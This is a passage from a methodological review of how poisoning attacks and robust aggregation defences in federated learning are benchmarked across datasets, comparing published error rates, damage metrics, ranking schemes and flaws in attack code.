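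None of these measures reliably shows whether MNIST or HAR was damaged more. Their shares lost are 0.250 and 0.249, and HAR's would rise to 0.257 if its chance level were set at 0.81, the error rate from always guessing its most common activity. Because the published error rates have only two decimals, the MNIST ratio could be from 4.1 to 5.0 and the HAR ratio from 3.4 to 4.1. The 0.02 gap between their differences is about as large as the margin of error from the limited number of test examples, even before counting variation between runs.

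### Which clean score to subtract

Damage measures how much an attack raises a system's own error rate, so it leaves out any error the defence adds when nobody attacks. Without an attack, the error rate of trimmed mean exceeds that of FedAvg by 0.01 on MNIST, 0.02 on HAR, 0.03 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.08 on faces. Label flipping on faces raises the error rate of trimmed mean from 0.31 to 0.33. That is damage of 0.02, which leaves out most of the 0.10 gap between 0.33 and the 0.23 that FedAvg reaches without an attack.

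Taking the clean score from another paper is worse. Wizwand lists AdaBFL error rates of 9% on Fashion-MNIST, 4.5% on HAR and 25.7% on CIFAR-10, without naming an attack. Subtracting FedAvg's clean error rates in the FoundationFL tests gives "damage" of −9, −0.5 and 3.7 percentage points. The negative values arise because the two teams trained different clean models, as the two Fang teams did on Fashion-MNIST, not because an attack improved the model.

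The 1% for MNIST has the opposite problem, since it is a clean score with no attacked score to compare it with. Calculating damage for AdaBFL would require both scores from the same set-up on each dataset.

### Defences change places

The FoundationFL results also show defences changing order between datasets. Each cell gives the error rate under the Trim attack, then under Min-Max.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | HAR | CIFAR-10 |
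|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.25 |
| Median | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.84 / 0.27 |
| GAS + trimmed mean | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.26 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.90 / 0.25 |
| GAS + median | 0.26 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.41 / 0.16 | 0.90 / 0.25 |
| FoundationFL + trimmed mean | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
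| FoundationFL + median | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.23 |

Under Min-Max, GAS with trimmed mean has a lower error rate than plain trimmed mean on MNIST (0.10 against 0.19) and HAR (0.12 against 0.16). It does slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST (0.26 against 0.24), and the two tie on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that gradient splitting roughly halves the error rate under this attack.

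The Trim attack produces larger reversals. GAS with median has a slightly lower error rate than trimmed mean on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a much higher one on HAR (0.41 against 0.26). Plain median beats trimmed mean on those three datasets but loses on CIFAR-10, where neither result would be useful in practice.

The two versions of FoundationFL have the lowest error rates in the table on every dataset under both attacks. This is stronger evidence for FoundationFL than leading on only one dataset, though neither attack was designed to target it.

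Even the ranking of the datasets depends on the defence, so it makes little sense to call a dataset "hard to defend" without naming the defence. For trimmed mean under the Trim attack, the difference is smaller on HAR than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. For FoundationFL with trimmed mean, it is larger on HAR (0.03) than on MNIST (0.00) or Fashion-MNIST (0.01).

### What changes along with the dataset

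The researchers changed much more than the data when they moved from one dataset to another, so such results don't establish that, for example, photographs are easier to poison than sensor readings.

| Change from MNIST to | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | rounds, from 2,000 to 3,000 |
| HAR | model, number of clients, division among clients, rounds |
| CIFAR-10 | model, batch size, learning rate, rounds and possibly the division among clients |

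The learning rate for CIFAR-10 is 0.005, which is 16 times the rate for the other three datasets. The other published rates suggest that the code sums gradients over a batch. If it does, the effective rate for CIFAR-10 is 20 times as high, because its batches are also larger.

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues repeated their MNIST experiments under four other set-ups, and the results give an idea of how much the set-up matters. Each arrow goes from the clean error to the error under the Trim attack.

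| Set-up on MNIST | Trimmed mean | Difference | Median | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.06 → 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Network with one layer of filters | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Server samples 30 of 100 clients | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 → 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Server samples 300 of 1,000 clients | 0.06 → 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.06 → 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Each client has only four digits | 0.08 → 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.58 | 0.51 |

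For trimmed mean, the difference varies more within MNIST (0.14 to 0.34) than between MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HAR (0.19 to 0.26).

CIFAR-10 looks like an exception, with differences of 0.54 for trimmed mean and 0.59 for median, but the difference for median is almost as large on MNIST when each client has only four of the ten digits. The paper gives no value of $h$ for CIFAR-10, so a more uneven division of the data could partly explain the large differences there.

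A single comparison can't separate the effects of several simultaneous changes. With trimmed mean, the damage is 0.02 lower on HAR than on MNIST. If using logistic regression on HAR lowers the damage by 0.07, as the other network did on MNIST, the sensor readings would have to be more vulnerable than the digits by 0.05 to produce this result. If instead the natural split raises the damage by 0.13, as the four-digit split did, the sensor readings would have to be less vulnerable by 0.15 to produce the same result.

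The same applies to reversals between defences. Median beats trimmed mean in the default MNIST set-up but loses in the other four, so its loss on CIFAR-10 doesn't need an explanation specific to photographs.

The Min-Max reversal on Fashion-MNIST comes closest to showing an effect of the data. The Fashion-MNIST and MNIST experiments use the same model, number of clients, value of $h$, batch size and learning rate, and GAS with trimmed mean beats plain trimmed mean in all five MNIST set-ups. But training on Fashion-MNIST ran for 1,000 more rounds, and the reversal is only 0.02, with no measure of spread between runs in the table. Running both datasets for 3,000 rounds with several random seeds would test whether the data causes the reversal and would take little extra compute.

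### A second set of results

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) propose an attack in which the malicious clients never communicate, and test it on the same four classification datasets. Each malicious client trains honestly, then moves its result in the opposite direction by a distance that depends on how the global model has changed in past rounds. For each parameter, the client takes the median of those changes and adds four times their typical deviation from it. The norm of the resulting vector sets the distance.

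Damage here is the difference, in percentage points, between average accuracy with and without the attack. Each average covers the final 10% of rounds, which on MNIST is about the last 27 of 275.

The table shows the accuracy drops for trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients (fake ones for PoisonedFL).

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Trim | Min-Max | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.7% | 21.3 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
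| Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | – | – | 25.4 | 19.0 |
| HAR | 96.8% | 3.3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.4% | 52.4 | 16.0 | 50.9 | 51.2 |

The dashes replace figures that are hard to trust. For Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives results for two networks, but the Min-Max drops under trimmed mean, median and FedAvg are identical for both to two decimals. Most of the Trim drops also match. Two networks are unlikely to produce so many equal values, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

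Under the Trim attack, the drops on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are close to those in the FoundationFL tests. The MNIST drop is 21 points in both studies, and the CIFAR-10 drops are 52 and 54 points. The HAR drops differ widely, at 3 and 19 points.

Both HAR tests used the same kind of model, number of clients, malicious share, number of rounds and batch size, so the gap most likely comes from what the attacker knew. Mouri and colleagues let the Trim attacker see only the malicious clients' updates, while the attacker in the FoundationFL tests saw every client's. In an MNIST test described earlier, a similar restriction more than halved trimmed mean's error rate under attack.

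The learning rates also differed, and the test data may have differed too. *XFED* describes reserving 25% of each person's records for testing in the HAR experiment, but a table of settings lists 2,947 test records, or 29% of the total.

If the attacker's knowledge matters so much, the close match on MNIST is surprising. The two studies also used different networks, numbers of rounds and data splits for MNIST (IID in one, label skew in the other). These differences may have cancelled out.

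The choice of attack matters at least as much as the choice of dataset here. A benchmark that relied on this version of the Trim attack would make trimmed mean look almost immune on HAR, but PoisonedFL and XFED each do 15.5 points of damage there.

If we use the strongest attack in each row instead, the drops are 52 points on CIFAR-10, 25 on Fashion-MNIST, 21 on MNIST and 16 on HAR. The datasets fall in the same order in the FoundationFL results. This agreement is some evidence of a stable pattern, but both teams followed the custom of training a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on HAR, so the pattern could be due to the models as easily as to the data.

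Fashion-MNIST allows a partial check of the model's effect, because Mouri and colleagues trained both AlexNet, a convolutional network, and a small fully connected network on it. The table uses the AlexNet results. With the smaller network, the drop is 11.8 points under PoisonedFL instead of 25.4, and 12.2 under XFED instead of 19.0. The smaller network's largest drop, excluding the attacks with suspicious figures, is 15.1 points, which would put Fashion-MNIST below MNIST and about level with HAR. So changing the model alone can change a dataset's place in the ranking.

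The ranking of the defences also reverses between datasets in these results. FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, loses 36.1 points on MNIST under XFED, compared with 15.2 for trimmed mean. On HAR, it loses only 6.8 points, compared with 15.5 for trimmed mean. These gaps are much larger than those in the Min-Max reversal in the FoundationFL results.

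FLTrust has the smallest drop under XFED on all four datasets, between 1.8 and 8.8 points. However, its clean data were a nearly ideal sample, with an equal number of examples from each class. On the purchase dataset, making that sample more lopsided lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 61.9%.

*XFED* also shows a weakness of the difference as a measure. When the researchers made the clients' purchase data more uneven, clean accuracy fell and the accuracy drop under attack shrank. They attribute the smaller drop to the lower starting point. On 100 classes, a model with 60% clean accuracy can lose at most about 59 points before it reaches chance level, while one with 75% can lose 74. A smaller difference on more uneven data therefore doesn't by itself mean that the attack has become weaker. The share lost corrects for the lower starting point.

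### Adding Shakespeare

An overall score for all five datasets would have to combine error rates with a perplexity. A simple average doesn't work because Shakespeare's share of it depends on whether the error rates are written as percentages or fractions. In percent, AdaBFL's error rates on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR and CIFAR-10 are 1, 9, 4.5 and 25.7, and its Shakespeare perplexity is 3.721. The average of these five numbers is 8.8, and Shakespeare contributes 8% of the total. If the same error rates are written as fractions (0.01, 0.09, 0.045 and 0.257), the average is 0.82 and Shakespeare contributes 90%.

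The share lost has no units, so it seems to offer a way out. For a language model, the natural version uses the average log-loss $L$ instead of the error rate:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{L_1 - L_0}{L_c - L_0}$$

Suppose an attack raises perplexity from 3.7 to 8, with a vocabulary of 90 characters.

1. The clean log-loss is ln 3.7 = 1.308.
2. The log-loss under attack is ln 8 = 2.079.
3. At chance level it is ln 90 = 4.500.
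4. The share lost is (2.079 − 1.308)/(4.500 − 1.308) = 0.24.

This is almost the same as the 0.25 for trimmed mean on MNIST. But the result depends on the choice of metric and chance level, which have nothing to do with the attack. Using perplexity instead of its logarithm gives (8 − 3.7)/(90 − 3.7), or 0.05, which makes Shakespeare look barely damaged. A chance level based on character frequencies would be lower than 90. If it were 27, the share lost in log-loss would be 0.39, slightly more than on Fashion-MNIST.

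Comparing a share of log-loss with a share of error also assumes that losing a quarter of one is as bad as losing a quarter of the other. The same attack can affect the two very differently. In an earlier example, an attack left next-character accuracy unchanged at 65% but raised perplexity from 2.6 to 5.8, so the share lost is zero for accuracy and 0.23 for log-loss.

They also behave differently when training fails. A failed image classifier usually has a share lost of about 1, but perplexity has no upper limit. A model whose perplexity rises from 3.7 without an attack to 1,000 under attack has a share lost of 1.75. If the share is 0.25 on each of the other four datasets, the average over all five is 0.55, although the defence did reasonably well on four of them. Capping the share at 1 lowers the average to 0.40, but the cap is another arbitrary choice, and it hides the difference between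 a model that guesses and one that is confidently wrong.

Scoring Shakespeare by next-character error rate would put all five datasets in the same units, but the chance level would still be debatable. If accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.45, the share of above-chance accuracy lost is 0.31 when the baseline is guessing a random character and 0.40 when it is always predicting a space.

### Averaging ranks

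Another approach is to rank the defences on each dataset and average the ranks. Ranks don't depend on units, logarithms or chance levels, so ranks based on perplexity can be averaged with ranks based on error rates. Ranking also limits the effect of a single very bad score, because a defence can't rank lower than last.

What this hides is the size of the gaps. Take the error rates of trimmed mean and GAS with median under the Trim attack:

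| Dataset | Trimmed mean | GAS + median | Winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.27 | 0.26 | GAS + median | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.47 | 0.44 | GAS + median | 0.03 |
| HAR | 0.26 | 0.41 | trimmed mean | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.90 | trimmed mean | 0.11 |

Each rule wins twice, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. But GAS with median wins by 0.01 and 0.03 and loses by 0.15 and 0.11, so most people choosing between the two would prefer trimmed mean.

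Average ranks also depend on which other defences are in the comparison. If plain median and GAS with trimmed mean are added to the table, the average rank is 2.25 for trimmed mean and 2.88 for GAS with median. They are no longer tied, although neither rule's results have changed. A researcher could shift the ranking, deliberately or not, by adding weak defences that fall between two others on some of the datasets.

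A failed defence can also rank well. Trimmed mean ranks first of these four rules on CIFAR-10 with an error rate of 0.79. And when rules are nearly equal, their ranks can depend on how many decimal places are reported. Under Min-Max on CIFAR-10, trimmed mean and both versions of GAS have an error rate of 0.25, and a third decimal place would probably have ranked them first, second and third.

Finally, averaging equally over datasets gives image classification 60% of the weight, because three of the five datasets consist of small images in ten classes. Sensor readings and text get 20% each. A defence that ranked first on all three image datasets and last of six on HAR and Shakespeare would have an average rank of 3, the same as one that ranked third on every dataset. The second is probably the better choice for someone who doesn't yet know what kind of data the clients will hold.

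## Does an easy dataset make a defence look strong?

Without an attack, a small network can classify about 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues call the dataset "intrinsically robust" in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023), because they think poisoning does little harm to such a simple task. If they are right, a low error rate on MNIST under attack may be due more to the easy task than to the defence. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to more defences and a language task.

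### What 50 papers tested

Both works rest on a survey of 50 papers that propose defences. Their best-known finding is that about 30% of these papers rely on MNIST, but what "rely" means changed between the two. In 2023, Khan and colleagues wrote that 30% base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, and their examples include papers that also use other datasets. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, around 30% use only MNIST. But only seven of the 50 papers (14%) use MNIST alone in the table where Khan and colleagues classify each one.

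Some of the other shares are also higher than a count of that table gives:

| Practice | Share stated | Count in the classification |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST is the only dataset | about 30% | 7 (14%) |
| Client data are IID | about 50% | 22, plus one marked "both" |
| Only simple attacks | about 40% | 14 (28%), or 20 (40%) with those that add a backdoor |
| Cross-device training | 24% | 12 (24%) |
| Results for individual clients | 4% | 1 (2%) |

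"Simple attacks" here means label flipping, random noise, reversing an update's sign and close variants. A backdoor is a targeted attack with a planted trigger.

The broader complaint still holds after the recount, since 35 of the 50 papers use MNIST in some way. CIFAR-10 appears in 28, Fashion-MNIST in 17, HAR in two and Shakespeare in one.

### Trimmed mean on easy and hard images

To show the effect of the dataset, Khan and colleagues ran trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients and the Trim attack. Converted to error rates, their results were:

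| Dataset | No attack | Trim attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.02 |
| FEMNIST | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Tests on MNIST alone would make trimmed mean look nearly immune to an attack designed to break it, which is a good reason to test on other datasets. But every run used the defence, so the results can't show whether MNIST is "intrinsically robust", meaning robust without a defence.

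The training method also matters a great deal. These runs used FedAvg, in which each client takes several gradient steps before sending its update. About 40% of the surveyed papers use FedSGD, in which each client sends the gradient from a single batch. In an earlier experiment with FedSGD, trimmed mean and 2,000 rounds, the Trim attack raised the error rate on MNIST from 0.04 to 0.19. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.013 in only 50 rounds, and the attack raised it to 0.033. On MNIST, the same attack against the same rule thus added 0.15 to the error rate in the FedSGD experiment, 0.02 in the FedAvg one and 0.21 in the FoundationFL tests.

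Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since a model that learns in fewer rounds gives the attacker less time. Tuning may also explain part of it, because they tuned FedAvg's settings for accuracy but set FedSGD to match the accuracy in earlier papers.

Local training may also make honest updates point in more similar directions. By the earlier estimate, the Trim attack shifts a trimmed mean by about 0.42 standard deviations of the honest values. If the honest average is 0.2 standard deviations after one gradient step, the attack can reverse it. After 13 steps in the same direction, the average is 13 times as large, but the random differences between batches grow only by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. The average is then about 0.72 standard deviations, too large for the attack to reverse. Differences due to non-IID data don't cancel out over more steps, so the benefit should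 be smaller when clients' data differ greatly.

### FedRecover

The strongest evidence for the complaint about MNIST comes from FedRecover, a three-stage defence that repairs a model after an attack.

1. During the original training, the server saves every client update and every global model.
2. Once it has identified the malicious clients, it starts again without them. For the first few rounds, the remaining clients compute exact updates.
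3. In most later rounds, the server estimates the updates from its records, which saves the clients work. It asks for exact updates only at intervals and in the last few rounds.

The estimate for client $i$ is

$$\hat g_i = \bar g_i + H_i(\hat w - \bar w)$$

where $\bar g_i$ and $\bar w$ are the saved update and global model from that round, $\hat w$ is the model under repair, and $H_i$ approximates how the client's update changes when the model changes. The estimate gets less reliable as the repaired model moves away from the saved one.

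The original FedRecover paper drew most of its results from MNIST. Khan and colleagues could not obtain the code, so they wrote their own version and checked it against the published results. On MNIST, FedRecover lowered the error rate of a poisoned model from 0.20 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 of a model trained without malicious clients. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the rate from 0.36 to 0.27, compared with a best possible 0.25. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the repaired models' error rates remained 0.11 and 0.19 above the best possible. Even without an attack on the original training, FedRecover raised the error rate from 0.18 to 0.21 on FEMNIST and from 0.34 to 0.39 on CIFAR-10.

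The training setup also differed between datasets. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs used 2,000 rounds of FedSGD, while FEMNIST used 200 rounds of FedAvg and CIFAR-10 used 100. Based on the published settings, clients sent exact updates more often on the harder datasets, in about 17% of rounds on FEMNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 11% on MNIST. FedRecover therefore did worse on CIFAR-10 even though it relied less on estimates there.

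A simpler test compares FedRecover with ordinary retraining. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues measured an error rate of about 0.24 for FedRecover when it used exact updates in about 20% of 200 rounds. Training a new model for 40 rounds with only honest clients needs the same number of exact updates and gave an error rate of about 0.20. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, both methods recovered fully, so FedRecover's success on these easy datasets wasn't evidence that its estimated updates helped.

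FedRecover also depends on finding the malicious clients first. In a FEMNIST test, the server missed half of the 60 malicious clients and wrongly excluded half of the 240 honest ones. The repaired model's error rate was 0.41, hardly better than the poisoned model's 0.43.

### When MNIST is the hard case

FLDetector is a defence that predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients that keep deviating from the prediction. Khan and colleagues first tested it with small random changes to the clients' features or labels. It found all the malicious clients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but none on FEMNIST. They suggest that honest updates are more alike on simple tasks, which makes a malicious one easier to detect.

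They then designed an attack that keeps each malicious update close to FLDetector's prediction. The table shows the share of malicious clients that FLDetector missed when 20% of clients were malicious.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | 100% | 30% | 33% | 100% |
| FedAvg | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |

On MNIST, FLDetector went from detecting every malicious client to detecting none. It did better on CIFAR-10, even though that dataset is much harder to learn. With FedSGD on MNIST, it also wrongly flagged 45% of the honest clients as malicious.

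The StackOverflow test is further evidence that difficult tasks aren't always easy to poison. Each client was one of 342,477 users of the programming site, and the model predicted the next word of a post from a 10,000-word vocabulary. The server picked 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds. This is the only experiment in either work that includes plain averaging, with no robust rule.

The attack did significant harm to plain averaging when 20% of clients were malicious, although Khan and colleagues summarise it as having no effect. Their summary holds only for small malicious shares, and they put the limit at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another. At 2%, a sample of 50 clients includes one malicious client on average, and about 36% of rounds include none.

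Even the lower limit is notable, because Shejwalkar and colleagues had found that a share of 0.01% could harm plain averaging on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and the purchase dataset. The StackOverflow task was not easy, since the model's accuracy was below about 25% even without an attack. The server's use of Adam may have helped, because Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its updates and so limits how far a single huge update can move the model.

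### The same attacks without a defence

Testing whether MNIST is intrinsically robust requires attacking a model that has no defence. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues did this by including FedAvg in their comparison with FoundationFL. The table gives FedAvg's error rates with 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | No attack | Label flipping | Gaussian | Trim | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
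| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| HAR | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.23 |

MNIST is the least damaged dataset under label flipping but the most damaged under Gaussian noise and Min-Max, which both reduce its model's accuracy to chance. The worst attack on each dataset causes damage of 0.85 on MNIST, 0.61 on CIFAR-10, 0.33 on HAR and 0.20 on Fashion-MNIST.

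How easy a dataset is to learn therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to poison. MNIST and HAR have the same clean error, but Gaussian noise raises the error by 0.85 on one and 0.08 on the other. CIFAR-10 has the highest clean error, yet Min-Max raises it by only 0.01.

Khan and colleagues left HAR out of their tests because it seemed as simple as MNIST, citing a reported accuracy of 98% with a simple network. The FedAvg results show that this was a poor reason. Under the Trim attack, the undefended HAR model had a higher error rate than the MNIST model (0.38 against 0.32), and results for the two datasets were quite different under the other three attacks.

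It would be just as wrong to conclude that MNIST is intrinsically fragile. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues repeated the MNIST tests in four other set-ups, and the two collapses often disappeared:

| FedAvg on MNIST | No attack | Gaussian | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Network with one layer of filters | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Server samples 30 of 100 clients | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
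| Server samples 300 of 1,000 clients | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Each client has only four digits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Gaussian noise makes the model useless only in the default set-up, while Min-Max does severe damage in three of the five set-ups. A claim about how easily an attacker can poison MNIST therefore has to specify the attack, the model and how the clients take part.

### Possible explanations

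Nobody has established why the default MNIST model collapses under Gaussian noise while the Fashion-MNIST model is barely affected. The amount of noise can't explain the difference, because both tasks use the same network, learning rate, number of clients and malicious share, which makes the averaged noise the same size in each round. Fashion-MNIST even trains for 1,000 more rounds, so the noise has longer to build up.

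The honest updates may differ instead. A model's gradients shrink as it fits its training data, so a model with a clean error of 0.05 may produce smaller honest updates than one with 0.18. Smaller updates would correct less of the error that noise introduces, making an easy task more fragile late in training.

HAR doesn't fit this explanation unless the type of model matters too. Its clean error is also 0.05, but its model is logistic regression, whose loss has no bad local minima where training could get stuck. The MNIST network has units that output zero when their input is negative. If noise pushes enough of them into that state for all images, their gradients vanish and training can't make them active again. A different MNIST network has a much lower error rate, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

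Chance may also play a part. If the default set-up is close to the point where training fails, another random seed might give 0.10 instead of 0.90.

The Min-Max results are harder to reconcile with the idea that honest updates lie closer together on simple tasks. A Min-Max attacker stays within the distance between honest updates, so tighter clustering should weaken the attack. Yet on MNIST, the attack did severe damage in the default set-up.

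Training on both image datasets for 2,000 rounds with several seeds would help separate these explanations. The researcher would need to record the size of the honest and malicious parts of each averaged update, and the share of units that output zero for every image.

### Credit only for damage prevented

The practical lesson is to run plain averaging under the same attack on every dataset. A defence can take credit only for damage that would otherwise have happened:

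$$\text{damage prevented} = E_{\text{FedAvg, attacked}} - E_{\text{defence, attacked}}$$

On HAR under the Trim attack, trimmed mean lowers the error rate by 0.12, from 0.38 with FedAvg to 0.26. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for trimmed mean and the second is for FoundationFL with trimmed mean, both calculated from the results of Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Gaussian | Trim | Min-Max |
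|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.05 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.05 / 0.03 | −0.09 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.11 |
| HAR | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.30 | −0.02 / 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.04 / 0.58 | −0.02 / 0.00 |

In the FoundationFL comparison of the previous section, FedAvg has an error rate of 0.23 under Min-Max on CIFAR-10 even without a defence, so there was no damage to prevent. The defences' error rates, all between 0.23 and 0.27, are therefore not evidence that they stop the attack. This test can show only how much accuracy a defence loses.

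FoundationFL's 0.05 on MNIST under Min-Max is some of the best evidence for this defence, because the undefended model fails completely. MNIST is therefore not always too easy to test a defence.

Negative values mean that the defence did worse than no defence. Under Trim on Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean has an error rate of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for FedAvg. The FedAvg control shows whether a test was demanding, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe on a real server, because an attacker who knew the server used it would choose an attack other than Trim.

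A benchmark should therefore ideally include at least one attack that works well against averaging, as well as attacks aimed at the defence. If the undefended model survives all of them, the attacks were too weak to show much about the defence. This adds only modest computation, since six attacks on five datasets require 30 additional FedAvg runs, which can serve as the control for every defence in the comparison.

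When Xu and colleagues tested FedAvg on Shakespeare, its accuracy fell sharply under ByzMean, and this result can serve as such a control. A defence that keeps next-character accuracy above 60% under that attack has prevented substantial damage.

### How uneven clients change the answer

More uneven client data can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the attack and the rule. Each cell below gives two error rates, the first for the default MNIST split and the second for clients that each hold only four of the ten digits.

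| Rule | Label flipping | Trim | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.11 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.12 |
| Median | 0.09 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.19 / 0.19 |

Label flipping, which hardly affected MNIST in the default set-up, becomes a serious attack against all three rules. The Trim attack does more damage to trimmed mean and median but less to FedAvg. This may be because, when few clients have examples of a digit, robust rules can discard the honest values needed to learn it, while averaging keeps them.

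The kind of unevenness matters as well as the amount. On Fashion-MNIST with trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues compared the label-skew split with a Dirichlet split, which also gives clients very different amounts of data. Converted to error rates, their results were:

| Split | No attack | Trim attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label skew, h = 0.1 (IID) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Label skew, h = 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
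| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The damage was three times as large under the most uneven Dirichlet split as under the most uneven label-skew split (h = 0.9), even though the label-skew split is more uneven by the standard deviation of the class shares (0.27 against 0.21). Khan and colleagues attribute the greater damage to the lack of similar clients under a Dirichlet split, which makes a malicious update easier to hide. The varying amounts of data could also contribute, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

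Dyn-Opt, a stronger attack than Trim, widened the gap. It pushes the malicious updates as far as it can in a direction based on the honest updates without the aggregation rule filtering them out. At α = 0.1, the error rate was 0.49 under Dyn-Opt and 0.41 under Trim. An easy dataset like Fashion-MNIST can therefore be a demanding test if the split is difficult and the attack is strong.

FedRecover's results on Fashion-MNIST also show why the undefended score is needed. Khan and colleagues used FedSGD for 500 rounds and reported accuracies, which the table converts to error rates in percent. The "poisoned" column gives the model's error rate before the repair.

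| Split | Best possible | Poisoned | After FedRecover | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label skew, h = 0.3 | 14.77 | 21.32 | 21.75 | −0.43 |
| Label skew, h = 0.7 | 14.83 | 38.95 | 27.44 | 11.51 |
| Label skew, h = 1 | 15.40 | 64.17 | 53.10 | 11.07 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.7 | 15.34 | 22.70 | 23.54 | −0.84 |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.3 | 15.00 | 26.29 | 28.31 | −2.02 |

FedRecover made a useful difference only in the two label-skew splits where the attack was severe, and it made both Dirichlet results worse. Khan and colleagues conclude instead that it works well when clients are similar and poorly when they are very uneven. They judge it by its distance from the best possible model, which grows from 7 points at h = 0.3 to 38 at h = 1. But at h = 0.3, the repaired model was slightly worse than the poisoned one, and its error rate was close to the best possible only because the attack had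 done less damage.

Uneven classes can also make a defence look stronger than it is when judged by the overall error rate. Khan and colleagues tested trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the examples from every class except one. The Trim attack raised the overall error rate by 20 points, from 32% to 52%, compared with 28 points on the balanced dataset. Accuracy on the large class fell from 86% to 64%, but the published averages imply that accuracy on the other nine classes fell by roughly half, from about 48% to 23%.

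## Making results comparable across papers and datasets

Two public tests of Krum on MNIST give results that can't come from the same experiment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, measured an average accuracy of 70.4% under eight attacks, with IID data and one gradient step per round. The *Byzantine-FL Attack Arena Leaderboard*, which a software project publishes, reports 90.9% under the most harmful attack. It lists FLPoison, the software Zhang and colleagues released, as the source of its attacks. A rule's worst result can't be higher than its average over the same attacks, so the tests must differ in some setting, such as the number of malicious clients, the strength of the attacks or the exact list of them.

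### Why papers on the same dataset disagree

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of targeted attacks with planted triggers, lists many such differences. Papers that use a Dirichlet split set α to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. With ten classes, the standard deviation of each class's share of a client's data is then 0.17, 0.12 or 0.09, respectively. Some papers weight clients by their amount of data and others don't. Depending on the experiment, malicious clients attack in a single round, at fixed intervals or throughout a long window. Some papers also give all malicious clients the same dataset. Most papers ignore this detail, but Dao and colleagues found that it greatly affects how well an attack works and how long its effect lasts.

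Errors in code are harder to spot. Most of the attack code that Dao and colleagues examined adds the trigger after the software has rescaled the pixel values, but a real attacker can only change the image before that step. The official code for one attack, A3FL, let poisoned pixels range from −2 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, and the attack became much weaker once Dao's team fixed this. The code for another attack, 3DFed, contains a faulty version of a defence called DeepSight, which miscalculates the distances between clusters of updates and so misses malicious ones. Results against that version do not show whether an attack can beat DeepSight as it was proposed.

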